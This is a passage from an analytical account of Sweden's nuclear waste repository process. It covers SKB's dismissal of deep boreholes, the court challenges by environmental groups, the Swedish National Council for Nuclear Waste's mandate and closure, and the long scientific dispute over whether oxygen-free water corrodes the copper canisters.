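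MKG published an evaluation of the borehole method in December 2006 (MKG 2007), more than four years before SKB applied. MKG argued that boreholes might be safer than KBS-3, would make it harder for people to dig up the waste and would probably cost less. At the 2017 hearing, the British scientist Fergus Gibb, who had studied the method for decades, supported it. According to Gibb (2017), a filling around the waste packages would keep groundwater out or delay it, and together with the seals would prevent the hole from becoming a shortcut to the surface. Gibb said that excellent Swedish work in the late 1980s had encouraged the research, but that SKB had not really pursued it beyond the 1990s.

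SKB answered that none of the other methods it had described, including boreholes, met the requirements for final disposal. During the consultation, it had presented KBS-3 as the only method that could be ready within about 50 years. Its consultant thought nobody could foresee how society would develop beyond that point. According to Daoud and Elam, SKB considered the choice of method settled because governments had accepted the KBS concept when they allowed new reactors to start. SSM considered it disproportionate to keep the fuel in interim storage while borehole disposal was being developed.

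SSM had the better argument. No country had disposed of spent fuel in a deep borehole, and an operator would have to know what to do if a package got stuck halfway down. Waiting also has risks, because fuel in an interim store needs cooling, guards and a functioning state. By 2017 the government had no finished alternative to choose.

But one reason there was no alternative was that SKB had not developed one. The company was responsible for research into disposal, so it could choose which methods to study and then reject the others because nobody had studied them enough. The Nuclear Heritage Network's *Final repository plans in Sweden failed* quotes Rebecca Nordenstam of Naturskyddsföreningen, who made a similar point in January 2018. She said that drilling to five kilometres might have seemed unrealistic forty years earlier but was now possible, though the method needed refinement. MKG's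 grant could pay for a literature review but not for a test hole. To keep the option open, the government would have had to attach a condition to one of the earlier research programmes or pay someone else to do the work.

In *Leaks and Overflows*, the sociologists Soneryd and Sundqvist describe a broader pattern. After the protests against drilling in the 1980s, SKB invited municipalities to take part and accepted rock that was good enough instead of searching for the best. In their terms, SKB treated the protests as leaks to repair rather than as a reason to reconsider how it had defined the problem. Municipalities gained some access to the technical discussions, while national environmental organisations with their own experts stayed outside. SKB changed the role of the rock in its concept but never negotiated the system of barriers with outsiders.

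This fits what happened to the borehole demand well, because SKB could treat the choice of method as closed during the consultation. It fits the 2017 hearing less well, because there the organisations and their scientists could argue about the barriers and SKB had to answer. The court agreed with the organisations that the evidence on the canister was insufficient.

Milkas regarded boreholes as a possible solution but also wanted SKB to test a Dry Rock Deposit, a proposal from researchers at Stockholm University for a repository in drained rock that people could still reach and inspect. Deep boreholes, by contrast, would make the waste almost impossible to recover. An official reading both submissions could conclude that the critics opposed KBS-3 but did not agree on an alternative.

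### Six organisations against the government

On 27 April 2022, six organisations asked the Supreme Administrative Court to overturn the government's approval or send the case back. They were MKG, Naturskyddsföreningen, its Uppsala county and Östhammar associations, Friends of the Earth Sweden, and Nature and Youth Sweden (Fältbiologerna). Milkas and Oss were not among them.

This kind of review is narrower than an ordinary appeal. The court examines whether a government decision breaks a legal rule, mainly on the grounds the applicants raise. It can consider the facts and evidence, but it leaves distinctly political or discretionary judgements to the government. The English translation of the Supreme Administrative Court's judgment (2023) sets out three main grounds.

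The organisations' most important claim was that the approval broke the general rules of the Environmental Code. Under these rules, SKB must have the knowledge it needs to prevent harm, take precautions as soon as there is reason to suspect harm, and choose a suitable site. The organisations argued that the copper would probably corrode much faster than SKB assumed, that the clay might not swell as expected, and that the site was too close to the Baltic and too exposed to earthquakes.

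The court replied that the rules are general, leave considerable room for judgement, and apply only as far as compliance is reasonable given the costs and benefits. SKB had studied storage since the 1970s, there was no practical alternative to KBS-3, and the rock at Forsmark had few fractures. Scientific objections to the canister had led to new analyses, but these had not changed the conclusion that the method was safe. Investigations could also continue during the roughly 50 years in which the repository would receive canisters. The court found no sign that the government had misjudged the facts or exceeded its discretion.

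That answer settled the legal question but left the scientific one open. If SKB repeats an analysis and reaches the same conclusion, outsiders will be reassured only if someone independent has checked the work. SSM had reviewed it, but the organisations distrusted SSM's review as well.

Their second ground was that the environmental impact statement, which had to describe possible alternative designs and explain SKB's choice, did not describe the alternatives in enough detail. The court held that an applicant need only give an overall description of the main alternatives it has considered, and may leave out unrealistic ones. SKB, the environmental court and the government had all concluded that none of the alternatives in the statement was realistic, so no fuller description was necessary. Under this reading of the law, a critic who wants a thorough comparison must first get someone to develop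 the alternative.

The third ground was about timing. Projects that may significantly affect a site in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected nature areas, need a special permit. The organisations said the government should have assessed the repository's effects on such sites before approving it, and cited an earlier ruling on mining. The court answered that the mining law contained a special rule on when to make the assessment, and that no such rule applied here, so the assessment only had to come before the final permit.

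The organisations added material to their case in January 2023 and again on 8 May, three days before the court upheld the approval. The case then returned to the environmental court, which could set conditions but could no longer reject the application.

### How to tell when such a review is going wrong

The easiest failure to detect is a funded organisation doing no work. SERO took grants to attend the public meetings in 2006 and 2007, yet the state evaluation found no written comments from it. A funder can compare each grant with what the recipient submitted in an afternoon. This shows only whether the recipient wrote something, so the funder also needs to ask an independent specialist to judge the quality of a sample of the comments.

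MKG had too much to read. If two employees had each read one report a week, they would have needed nearly eight years just to read the roughly 800 scientific reports on Forsmark. MKG also commented on copper, clay, earthquakes, rare species, the financing of the waste system and how to warn future generations. An office of that size cannot have a specialist for each subject. One sign of overload is a submission that repeats an old objection without addressing SKB's latest answer to it.

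Gunnarsson proposed removing the ceilings and basing the size of the grants on the size of the project. More money would have helped, as would covering fewer subjects and spending enough on two or three of them to commission original analysis.

A small office also relies on the scientists who happen to be available. MKG's case against copper came largely from a few researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and if they were wrong, much of its case was wrong too. This reliance was understandable, because SKB paid for much of the research on its own method and independent specialists were scarce. Daoud and Elam report that the researchers suggested improving KBS-3 by coating the canisters with tin or gold, while MKG thought the corrosion results undermined the method more seriously. Anyone judging a funded review can trace its main claims to their sources, count how many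 independent groups support each one, and check whether the organisation claims more than its scientists do.

It was reasonable to fund two organisations with different strategies. Milkas could represent people who thought the whole method was wrong, and MKG would have found it harder to work inside the process if it had also had to speak for them. But the arrangement wastes effort when both organisations review the same documents and then make incompatible demands. The split also made Milkas's membership unstable. After Friends of the Earth left for MKG in 2019, several other groups joined and left Milkas over the next four years. According to Milkas, its present members are the Swedish Anti-nuclear Movement and Women for Peace.

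Critics who attend every meeting also risk making a consultation look more open than it is, a concern that sociologists of Swedish nuclear waste policy have often raised. Gunnarsson partly agreed. He said regular participation had made MKG "one of the family" and that people sometimes saw it as just another expert group, which could separate it from the public. But he thought taking part was worthwhile because it gave MKG information it might not otherwise have had. The grants had also let it hire staff, come to meetings better prepared and become a source for journalists. The test of whether participation is worthwhile is what SKB did after the meetings. If years of comments are recorded in the minutes but lead to no new documents, the organisation would do better to spend its time elsewhere.

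The same test applies to work on procedure. When MKG complained that SKB had closed the consultation without sharing its safety analysis, it was asking for a document that reviewers needed. Winning on Natura 2000 would mainly have moved an assessment to an earlier date, and would have produced no new information about the copper or the clay. The organisations had reason to try, since a court that defers to the government on technical judgement may still enforce a procedural requirement, and delay was useful to them while corrosion research continued. But delay alone is a poor use of money for a funder who wants a better safety case.

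## Setting up and running an independent scientific council

The government set up the Council twenty years before the first grants. Readers could allow for the fact that MKG and Milkas were arguing against SKB's plans, but the Council was supposed to be impartial. Because it could only advise, its influence depended on whether others trusted it and responded to it.

### After the drilling protests

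Protests against SKB's search for a site began in 1980, when SKB sent out drilling teams without telling local communities first. University geologists helped residents question the planned design. Historians of technology argue that the protests exposed how narrow the programme was. Engineers and scientists had designed it, they dominated both SKB and the regulators, and they saw disposal as a technical problem. Birgitta Dahl, the energy minister, came to a similar view of the programme and set up the Council in 1985.

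The Council's first chair, Camilla Odhnoff, had been a plant physiologist, a government minister and a county governor. Anne-Marie Thunberg, a theologian, was one of the most influential early members. In September 1987 the Council and the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel, an agency that then reviewed SKB's research, held a seminar on acting ethically under uncertainty. *Kunskapsläget på kärnavfallsområdet 1987* (1987), which the Council published under its earlier name, KASAM, summarises the discussion. Participants distinguished uncertainty caused by human limitations from uncertainty about how society and the environment will develop. They also discussed what later generations would be responsible for and how much control they would need. The answer affects the repository's design, because a repository that people can reopen differs from one meant to be sealed and left.

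More workshops followed, each lasting two or three days. At first, 40 to 50 people attended, mainly university researchers and managers from SKB and the regulators. From 1992 the Council also invited local politicians and an anti-nuclear organisation. A later chief executive of SKB said that he and his colleagues had valued meeting people outside their usual circle.

The historians conclude that local protests and the Council together brought ethics and social science into the programme. Their conclusion is convincing on ethics, since no other body in the system was responsible for raising it. It is harder to credit the Council with SKB's decision to seek local consent, since the protests were reason enough for that. One of the historians was a member of the Council when they published the argument.

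The Council had less success when it asked for money. In 2002 it proposed a programme of social science research costing about SEK 10 million a year, run by the Council or another body independent of SKB. SKB replied that the law made it responsible for research, and the government gave the Council no funding. SKB then ran its own programme, with a board of university researchers to assess applications, and ended it in 2011, the year it applied to build the repository. *Utredning av Kärnavfallsrådet* (Grauers Berggren, Fabricius and colleagues, 2022), a study the Council commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Research, reports that members counted this programme among the Council's results. They could fairly take some credit for the idea, although SKB kept control of the research.

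### What the government changed in 1992, 2009 and 2018

In its early years the Council was hardly independent of the regulators. Its instruction required it to keep three agencies informed about each other's research and to advise them on request. Agency staff helped write the 1987 report, and the heads of two agencies attended the meeting that adopted it.

The government gave the Council more distance from the nuclear agencies in 1992. The Council then belonged administratively to the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel, which the government was closing and whose work it was moving to the Nuclear Power Inspectorate. The Swedish Government's *Committee terms of reference 1992:72* (1992) attached the Council directly to the environment ministry instead of moving it to the Inspectorate too. The terms gave it a chair and at most ten other members, charged its costs to the state budget, and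 required it to review each of SKB's research programmes within nine months.

In 2009 the government replaced these terms with the *Supplementary terms of reference for the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste* (2009), which required members to cover natural science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities. The Council had already recruited widely since 1985, but a minister who wanted a purely technical council would now have had to change the directive. The new terms also required the Council to assess SKB's applications, and SKB submitted the first one for the spent fuel repository in 2011. They dropped the duty to advise the regulators on request.

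The government revised the terms again in the *Supplementary terms of reference* of 2018, mainly to change how often the Council reported and how long it would last.

| Government text | Report on the state of knowledge | Main tasks added | End of the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction of 1985 | Every year | Sharing of research between agencies, advice on request | None stated |
| Directive of 1992 | Every three years | Review of SKB's research programmes | When the government decides on the repository |
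| Directive of 2009 | Every year | Assessment of applications, hearings, monitoring of other countries | When the government decides on the repository |
| Directive of 2018 | Every two years | None of importance | 31 December 2022, with extensions of at most five years at a time |

Ending the mandate with the government's decision suited the task of advising on that decision but made little sense for reviewing SKB's research, which was bound to continue for decades afterwards. The 2018 directive removed this link and allowed extensions, but it also meant that the government would have to renew the mandate of the Council that advised it. The government let the mandate expire at the end of 2022.

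Annual reports turned out to be too frequent. Several council members told Grauers Berggren and colleagues that the reports became more thorough once they had two years to write each one. A council of part-time researchers can probably produce one good report in that time, and a ministry seldom needs a new survey of the field every year.

### Opinions, reports and hearings

The Council published 149 documents from 2009 to 2022, according to Grauers Berggren and colleagues. The categories they list add up to 150: 66 consultation replies and other letters, 57 newsletters and information sheets, 11 state-of-knowledge reports, 11 other reports and 5 opinions on SKB's research programmes. The study's average of sixteen publications a year cannot be right, because 149 documents over 14 years is fewer than eleven a year. The Council also arranged 29 seminars, hearings and discussions, about two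 a year.

The opinions on the research programmes took the most direct aim at SKB's work. Kärnavfallsrådet's *Yttrande över SKB:s Fud-program*, the official list, has one for every programme from 2007 to 2022. In 2017 the Council set out what it needed to find in a programme in order to review it:

- a clear description of the planned research and the reasons for it
- an explanation of why SKB had chosen a particular method
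- the results so far, compared with research elsewhere
- the reasons for choosing particular research partners, and how they work together
- the size of each part, with a budget and a timetable

This is a good list for any reviewer who depends on the applicant's own account. If a plan has no budget, SKB can promise research on everything, and a reader cannot tell which questions it takes seriously.

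The Council normally had nine months to review SKB's programme, longer than SSM had. SKB submitted its 2022 programme on 29 September, and SSM had to send the government its opinion by 31 March. With its usual time, the Council could have read SSM's opinion before finishing its own and focused on what SSM had left out. But the Council was about to close, so it had only three months and produced a much shorter text.

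Kärnavfallsrådet's last opinion (2022) shows what a generalist reviewer can contribute. SKB had presented much of its planned work as bullet points, and the Council concluded that the programme resembled a business plan more than a research programme. It also pointed out that SKB had done most of its experiments with bentonites that suit the purpose well but cost more than others. If the company chose a cheaper clay for the repository, it would have to supplement or repeat some of its studies. A reviewer with enough time to compare the clays SKB has tested with those it may buy can see this without a laboratory.

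The state-of-knowledge reports covered more subjects, from the geology of the site to how to preserve knowledge of the repository for later generations, but never the whole field. KASAM's *Nuclear Waste, State-of-the-art Report 2004* (2004) explains that each report took up issues current in the debate, chosen partly according to what the members knew. This is reasonable, but a subject could be missing because no member understood it. The Council delivered its last such report on 1 March 2022, about a month after the government approved the repository. In the accompanying press release, *Efter regeringens beslut om ett slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle* (2022), it noted that the work would take at least another 70 years.

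Consultation replies were the largest category, and many had little to do with copper or clay. In a reply to the National Debt Office, Kärnavfallsrådet (2020) agreed that the Nuclear Waste Fund probably held too little money and added that unplanned costs could arise that the owners' securities did not cover. In 2011, when SKB applied, the Council put out 28 publications, its highest annual total. These included two extra reports and five news articles about the application, and eleven consultation replies and letters, five of which concerned requests for money from the fund. Five opinions on other bodies' grant applications seem a poor use of part-time members' time in the year the safety case arrived.

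The hearings brought SKB, SSM, the municipalities and the environmental organisations together. The Council asked the municipalities and organisations beforehand which questions they wanted to discuss. This was a clear improvement on the consultation, where SKB ran the meetings and wrote the minutes. Municipal representatives told Grauers Berggren and colleagues that people spoke freely and that more of them could take part. An industry representative was less impressed, saying other bodies had also provided such meetings.

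The Council held hearings on subjects well outside engineering. For instance, KASAM (2005) records that in autumn 2004 the Council decided to hold a seminar on how the reactor owners pay for disposal. It also held special seminars on scientific controversies, which it tried to mediate.

One municipal representative thought the openness might have made local people more willing to accept nuclear facilities. For the critics, that was the downside of being able to question SKB in public, in front of SSM and the municipality that held the veto.

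### Part-time members and empty seats

The government appointed the members and could dismiss them. The directives included no procedure for finding candidates. In practice, the Council told the ministry which expertise it lacked, and the ministry decided, sometimes ignoring the request.

Twenty people served as members or experts between 2009 and 2022, eleven with a background in the natural sciences and seven in the social sciences or humanities. The mix was wide even before the government wrote it into the directive. KASAM (2004) lists a plant geneticist as chair, a materials scientist as vice chair and an economic historian among the members. From 2005 to 2013 the chair was a politician from Oskarshamn, one of the two municipalities where SKB was investigating sites. That was an odd choice for a body whose value lay in having no stake in the project, even if the political experience was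 useful.

The case for including social scientists and philosophers is strongest where SKB's assumptions concern people. SKB will have to weld thousands of canisters correctly over several decades, with staff it has not yet hired and suppliers that may not yet exist. Whether workers report their mistakes affects the barriers as much as some of the chemistry does. The Council repeatedly raised questions about how people, technology and organisations interact. In its final report, it complained that SKB's latest research programme mentioned the subject without developing it (Kärnavfallsrådet, 2022).

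The drawback of appointing ethicists and sociologists is that they take seats engineers could fill, though a council of eleven has room for both. But by 2022 only eight seats were filled, because the government had stopped replacing members who left over the previous three years. Several members said the Council had lacked a geologist for about two years. During that time, the government approved a repository in the bedrock at Forsmark.

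A government can weaken a council by leaving seats vacant without explanation, whereas closing one requires a decision. A directive could set a deadline for filling vacancies and list the fields that must always have a member. It could also let the universities or an academy of sciences nominate candidates, so that the ministry would have to reject a named person to keep a seat vacant.

Members did the work in their spare time or on top of other posts, for little pay relative to the hours. Half of the eight who signed the last opinion were emeritus professors. This is perhaps unsurprising, since retired professors have time and don't need SKB's research money for their next project. But the Council says in its final report that its members kept up with new research as part of their professional roles, which is less certain for people who have left those roles.

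Low pay may have helped the Council's reputation, because nobody could accuse the members of doing it for the money. But it also limited what they could examine. Several members told Grauers Berggren and colleagues that they would have achieved more with better funding. Paying members for, say, one day a week would have cost little compared with the repository, and it would have let working researchers reduce their other duties.

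The secretariat prepared material for the reports and handled the consultation replies. At the end it consisted of an acting head and an assistant secretary. Members praised its work, but one wanted a larger office and another wanted staff with expertise in subjects such as law. With so few staff, the members had to do most of the analysis themselves. The Council could hire outsiders for particular tasks if it could afford them, for example to fill a gap in expertise until the government appointed someone.

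### Explaining a question or judging it

People in the municipalities, the ministry and the agencies were sometimes unsure what the Council's role was, although everyone understood the roles of SKB and SSM. One interviewee from the ministry or an agency said it was occasionally unclear whether the Council meant to shed light on a question or assess it, and that this had made discussions with the regulator harder.

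Confusion about the Council's role arose because the directives gave it two tasks: explaining important issues to politicians, municipalities and the media, and assessing SKB's programmes and applications. The Council considered its broad mandate an advantage. In the final report, it argued that it could raise questions that the authorities could not, because their legal duties were narrower. Municipal officials had reason to agree, since they used the Council's reports to prepare their own comments. Several interviewees, including Council members, also called it the voice of the public, a third role that no directive had given it.

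Explaining a dispute and assessing it are both worth doing, and one council can do both if readers know which they are getting. An explanatory report should set out the competing views fairly and may leave a question open. An assessment should reach a conclusion and give a level of confidence in it. The Council could easily have labelled each publication as one or the other. Mediation is harder to combine with assessment, because a company will be careful about what it admits to a mediator it expects to judge its application soon. Someone else should therefore chair mediation meetings.

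### The quarrel after 2015

The Council's membership changed in 2015, and many interviewees noticed a shift in its behaviour. Some said it had gone from reflecting on questions to taking positions and pressing for them. Others said it had taken a political direction. They traced the change to the appointment of one member.

People from the municipalities, the ministry and agencies, and some former members saw it as a problem that the Council had started to take positions. Industry representatives and some people from the ministry and agencies said this had affected which questions the Council raised. One municipal representative trusted the Council less than before and found its work less interesting. Interviewees from the environmental movement and other former members thought instead that the Council became more independent when it started to take positions.

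The environmental movement called a council independent if it reached its own conclusions, even if SKB and SSM disliked them, while the critics called it independent if it stayed out of the conflict. The directives support the first meaning, because the government had asked for the Council's "independent assessment" since 1992, and an assessor who never takes a side is of little use to anyone who has to decide.

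Praise and complaints from the parties don't prove much about the Council. The environmental organisations liked conclusions close to their own, and SKB had no reason to welcome criticism of its application. The municipal representative's loss of trust is more serious, because the municipalities were among the keenest readers of the Council's reports. But another municipal representative said the municipality had benefited greatly from the Council's warnings about the copper canister, the subject on which interviewees disagreed most.

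On this evidence, the Council became more outspoken, but nobody has shown that it became partisan. To show that, a critic would have to point to conclusions that went further than the research supported. Counting how often the Council agreed with MKG would not be enough, because MKG may have been right on those points.

The way the Council published its conclusions made the suspicion hard to dispel. All members and experts endorsed both the last opinion and the final report. Members told Grauers Berggren and colleagues that they could settle disagreements without watering down the text too much. This suggests they worked well together, but readers of a unanimous report cannot tell whether eight people reached the same view separately or one persuaded the rest. Signed dissents on disputed technical points would have helped, and so would a public statement of each member's ties to the industry,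 the authorities and the environmental movement.

### No duty to answer

SKB had to submit its research programmes for review but had no duty to respond to the Council's comments on them. A researcher whom Grauers Berggren and colleagues interviewed thought it would have been interesting if SKB had been forced to comment on the Council's views and deal with them.

The Council sent its last opinion, on SKB's R&D programme, to the government on 29 December 2022, two days before it closed. SSM's more favourable opinion followed in March 2023, and in October the government invited SKB to comment on both. According to MKG's *Government gives a go-ahead to SKB's R&D programme*, SKB replied on 8 November that it supported everything SSM had written, and did not mention the Council's opinion. The Council had closed almost a year earlier, so it could not object when the government approved the programme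 on 21 December.

MKG is hardly a neutral observer of SKB, and SKB may have acted on proposals that it did not answer in a letter. SSM found that SKB, in preparing its 2022 programme, had largely taken account of SSM's and the Council's comments on the 2019 programme. The Council wrote in its final report that its proposals had led SKB to do more research over the years. SKB did act on some proposals, but outsiders could not tell which ones it had accepted, rejected or overlooked.

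SKB had once been more forthcoming. In 1987, when the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel proposed changes to SKB's research programme, the company accepted most of them and explained why it opposed one, a ranking of possible sites. As part of its next programme, SKB published a separate report on the reviewers' comments, with a chapter on ethical questions. SKB had a good reason to reply to the board, which had asked the government for authority to impose the changes, whereas the Council could only offer advice.

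A duty to answer the Council's requests would not have obliged SKB to follow them. The Council's last opinion contained about a dozen specific requests, including five on the canister, three on the safety analysis and three on monitoring the repository. SKB could have said in a few pages whether it would meet each one, and if not, why. The government could have required this as a condition when it approved a programme, without changing the law. The requirement would also have put some pressure on the Council to make its requests precise enough to answer.

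Some of the unanswered points came up again three years later, when Stockholms universitet (2025) reviewed SKB's next research programme and referred to the Council's last opinion in its comments on the canister.

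## The dispute over copper corrosion, step by step

The dispute over the canister's copper shell began with a single experiment at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH), nearly two decades before the first grants to environmental organisations. It was almost forty years old when Stockholm University took up the canister in 2025. In the intervening years, the Council, SSM, the environmental court and the government all dealt with it. Copper corrosion was the only point on which the court found SKB's evidence of safety insufficient.

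### What 50 millimetres of copper has to withstand

Copper corrodes in air because oxygen attacks it, but a sealed repository should soon run out of oxygen. Workers will leave some air behind in the clay and the gaps around it, and the copper, minerals and microbes will use it up. According to standard chemistry, the remaining water hardly reacts with copper at all. The reaction in question is:

2 Cu + H₂O ⇌ Cu₂O + H₂

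Copper takes the oxygen from a water molecule, leaving hydrogen gas. The reaction is reversible and stops once enough hydrogen has built up. According to standard data, at room temperature this happens at a hydrogen pressure of around 10⁻¹⁶ bar. Ordinary air contains about five billion times as much hydrogen, so the reaction should stop almost as soon as it starts.

Sulphide is a more serious threat, and both sides accept that it is real. Groundwater contains a little of it, bacteria can produce more, and it turns copper into copper sulphide without oxygen. The clay limits the damage because sulphide diffuses through it slowly. The shell has to be thick enough to withstand the sulphide that gets through.

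The canister's copper shell is 50 millimetres thick, or 50,000 micrometres. To last 100,000 years, it can lose at most 0.5 micrometres a year on average. At that rate, copper takes about 140 years to lose the width of a human hair. A two-year laboratory test would have to detect a loss of one micrometre and rule out air leaking into the apparatus as the cause.

Corrosion can also concentrate in pits. If a pit deepens ten times as fast as the surface around it, an average loss of 0.05 micrometres a year would pierce the copper in 100,000 years. If the assumed copper chemistry is wrong, the error would affect all of the roughly 6,000 canisters, unlike a bad weld or a badly placed fracture in the rock.

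### An unexpected gas in 1986

*Hydrogen Evolution in Corrosion of Copper in Pure Water* (Hultquist, 1986) described an experiment at KTH that the Swedish Natural Science Research Council had funded. Hultquist put 1,460 square centimetres of thin copper foil in a closed vessel with 1.2 litres of purified water at about 24 °C. A probe above the water measured hydrogen, which stayed low for about 650 hours and then climbed steadily. Hultquist thought that leftover oxygen had at first consumed the hydrogen as fast as it formed.

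The foil also gained 21 milligrams, although the vessel had contained only about 12 milligrams of oxygen at the start, so the rest of the gain seemed to have come from the water. The corrosion rate was about 0.1 micrograms per square centimetre per hour, or roughly 1 micrometre a year. A canister losing copper that fast would last about 50,000 years.

An air leak could have explained the weight gain, though not the hydrogen. But Szakálos, Hultquist and Wikmark later acknowledged in *Corrosion of Copper by Water* (2007) that the hydrogen probe was unreliable because moisture disturbed it.

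Other researchers soon tried to check the result. Simpson and Schenk reported in 1987 that copper did not corrode under their conditions. Eriksen and two colleagues (1989) found no hydrogen in 61 days, more than twice as long as Hultquist had waited for it to appear, and argued that the proposed reaction was thermodynamically impossible. SKB had first published their work as a report.

In 1995 the Nuclear Power Inspectorate, SSM's predecessor, published another test, by Möller, who kept copper wires in water for two years in tubes sealed with either palladium or platinum foil. Hydrogen can escape through palladium but not through platinum, so if Hultquist was right, the copper in the palladium-sealed tubes should have corroded more. Möller found the same amount of oxidation in all the tubes and attributed it to traces of oxygen. By then Hultquist's claim looked refuted, and SKB kept copper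 as its canister material.

### The claim returns with better instruments

Szakálos, Hultquist and Wikmark replaced the probe with two new arrangements. Both used a palladium membrane, which lets hydrogen through but blocks other gases, so nothing else could produce the signal.

In the first, a pump drew off the hydrogen at room temperature for about 10,500 hours. After about 7,000 hours, the copper was releasing 0.37 nanograms of hydrogen per square centimetre per hour. If each molecule of hydrogen came from two atoms of corroded copper, as in the reaction above, the copper was losing about 0.23 micrometres a year. At that rate, it would lose 2.3 centimetres over 100,000 years, almost half the shell's thickness.

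The second arrangement had no pump, so the hydrogen could accumulate until the reaction stopped. At 73 °C the pressure levelled off at about 1 millibar, some 2,000 times the pressure of hydrogen in air. The foil again gained more weight than the oxygen in the vessel could explain. Szakálos and colleagues also ran the apparatus without copper and found no hydrogen in about 320 hours of heating. With copper, hydrogen first appeared about 150 hours after they raised the temperature.

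They proposed that the copper had formed a hydrogen-containing compound that was missing from the standard tables. This was a clever answer to the thermodynamic objection, since the tables can only rule out reactions between substances they list. But nobody had isolated the compound. The chemist Johansson replied in 2008 that it was unknown to science and would have to be more stable than the known copper oxides.

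A larger group, including Hultquist and Szakálos, then made the far more alarming claim in *Water Corrodes Copper* (2009) that a canister might need more than a metre of copper to last 100,000 years. They said they had done the work without a grant.

A metre in 100,000 years is 10 micrometres a year, over forty times the rate in the pumped experiment. The researchers got this figure by drawing a straight line on a logarithmic graph through very different kinds of measurements. The shortest covered 20 hours of copper loss from an alloy containing gold, and the longest covered 333 years of corrosion on coins from the wreck of the warship Vasa. The line implied that corrosion would speed up with time, which the researchers attributed to hydrogen entering the metal. But the water around the Vasa was full of hydrogen sulphide, and they later agreed that sulphur compounds had corroded the coins.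 The estimate of a metre therefore had little support, but this did not make the hydrogen measurements wrong.

SKB replied in a literature review that the mechanism was unproven and would not matter even if it were real. It argued that conditions in a repository are different and the reaction would quickly stop there.

### The Council's four meetings

Unlike SKB and the KTH group, the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste had no result of its own to defend. Its *Nuclear Waste State of the Art Report 2022* (2022) describes the meetings the Council arranged. In November 2009 it held an international conference on copper in oxygen-free water, with almost 300 participants. A year later it invited experts to a round-table discussion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which also covered the experiments SKB was planning. It arranged an international symposium in 2013. In 2014 it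 brought together researchers from KTH and Uppsala University, who had obtained different results, but the researchers did not reach agreement or find a way to reach it.

At the meetings, a small university group could question SKB's view in front of specialists from other countries, and those specialists could comment on experiments before SKB carried them out. But the Council could not pay for a test. It would have helped if someone had financed a joint experiment in which both groups agreed beforehand on the apparatus, the controls and the results that would prove each of them wrong. Instead, each side ran its own experiments and then criticised the other's.

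SSM's *A review of evidence for corrosion of copper by water* (2009) examined the two experiments from 2007, the possibility that the hydrogen came from the copper metal itself, and the evidence from natural copper deposits. Metallic copper has survived in the ground in some places for geological ages, which Szakálos and colleagues thought could be due to unusually high hydrogen levels or a lack of water there.

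SSM also commissioned a quality review, *Quality assurance review of SKB's copper corrosion experiments* (2010), because independent researchers doubted SKB's understanding of corrosion. MKG later used the review against SKB. MKG, which had no laboratory, published the researchers' papers on its website, pressed SKB and SSM for tests, and later put the researchers' evidence before the court.

### Who repeated the experiment, and who paid

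SKB and SSM both financed new studies. SSM published one by Hultquist's own group, which reported it again in a scientific journal as *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without O2 and the detection of produced hydrogen* (Hultquist, Graham and colleagues, 2015). The table lists the main studies from these years, based largely on the Council's survey of the literature.

| Study | Paid for or published by | Method | Result |
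|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Hermansson, 2011 | SSM | Repeated the KTH experiments | Copper may corrode, but the hydrogen readings were too weak to show how much |
| Hultquist and colleagues, first published 2013 | SSM | Copper in distilled water for about 19,000 hours | Hydrogen, and a corrosion product mainly in the outer 0.3 micrometres |
| VTT, a Finnish research centre, 2013 | SKB | Copper foil in flasks for up to three and a half years | No visible corrosion; hydrogen in one flask |
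| Uppsala University, 2013–2018 | SKB | Very pure copper and water, for up to 29 months | As much hydrogen without copper as with it |
| Microbial Analysis Sweden | SKB | Sealed glass tubes for 1.0 to 2.3 years | As much hydrogen without copper as with it |
| Posiva, the Finnish waste company | Posiva | Several grades of copper, the longest test over six years | One grade gave off hydrogen even without water; no corrosion products |

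The most useful check is to compare the amount of hydrogen with the amount of corroded copper. If water corrodes copper, each molecule of hydrogen produced must be accompanied by a matching amount of copper oxide or hydroxide. The hydrogen in the Finnish flask would have required a corrosion layer 200 nanometres thick, but the researchers measured about 6 nanometres. Copper corrosion could therefore explain only about 3 per cent of the gas. The flask had also lost weight, which suggested that water vapour had escaped through its seal and corroded the steel container around it.

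Posiva's result is also hard to reconcile with the claim, since copper that gives off hydrogen when dry must have contained it from the start. According to the Council, Hultquist's group never showed that the hydrogen matched the corrosion products.

The KTH researchers disputed the Uppsala study, saying that it had not controlled oxygen and hydrogen well enough and that the way the copper was prepared could have changed the outcome. The Uppsala group stood by its methods. In 2018 it and SKB published another experiment, using equipment in which only glass enclosed the water. They found no hydrogen above the background level, apart from gas escaping from one grade of copper.

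SKB or Posiva paid for most of the negative results, and SKB certainly wanted them, so it is fair to ask whether the funding influenced them. But several laboratories got the same result with different equipment, and they published enough detail for the KTH group to attack their methods. In 2018 another group, He and colleagues, found that copper corrosion depended strongly on traces of oxygen, and measured rates from below 1 micrometre to a few micrometres a year. A tiny oxygen leak could therefore cause as much corrosion as Hultquist attributed to water.

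These results make it unlikely that oxygen-free water corrodes copper fast enough to matter, but they don't fully explain why the 2007 apparatus produced hydrogen only when it contained copper. Other groups traced the hydrogen in their own equipment to steel or to the copper metal. That is good evidence, though not proof, of what may have happened at KTH.

The Council's survey covers the dispute from 1986 to 2021 and is the easiest introduction to it, but it contains at least one error. According to the survey, Hultquist's first experiment took place at 50 and 80 °C with added salt, but his paper describes pure water near room temperature.

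### Two opinions on 23 January 2018

By the time of the main hearing in 2017, the dispute had widened from water to everything that might damage the canister.

The Land and Environment Court (2018) found that five uncertainties about the canister were too serious to leave until after the government's decision:

- corrosion by oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide
- stress corrosion caused by sulphide, in which a metal under load cracks
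- hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen enters the metal and weakens it
- the effect of the fuel's radiation on pitting, stress corrosion and embrittlement

For the two sulphide problems, SKB also had to consider the "sauna effect", in which heat from the canister could drive moisture out through the clay before it is fully wet, leaving salts near the copper.

The court listed the uncertainties that SKB had already allowed for in its main safety report of about 900 pages. It then looked for others in the rest of the evidence, including what the opposing parties had written and said. It found none that SKB had left out for the clay, some that it considered minor for the rock, and significant ones for the canister.

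SKB's calculated risk was well below the legal limit, so there was room for some extra uncertainty. But given these five points, the court could not conclude that the repository would stay within the limit. It also held that research planned for after the government's decision could not count as evidence of safety. SKB therefore had to supply the missing evidence before the government could allow the repository. The court left SKB to work out what further investigation was necessary. All six people who gave the opinion agreed, and two of them were technical experts employed by the court.

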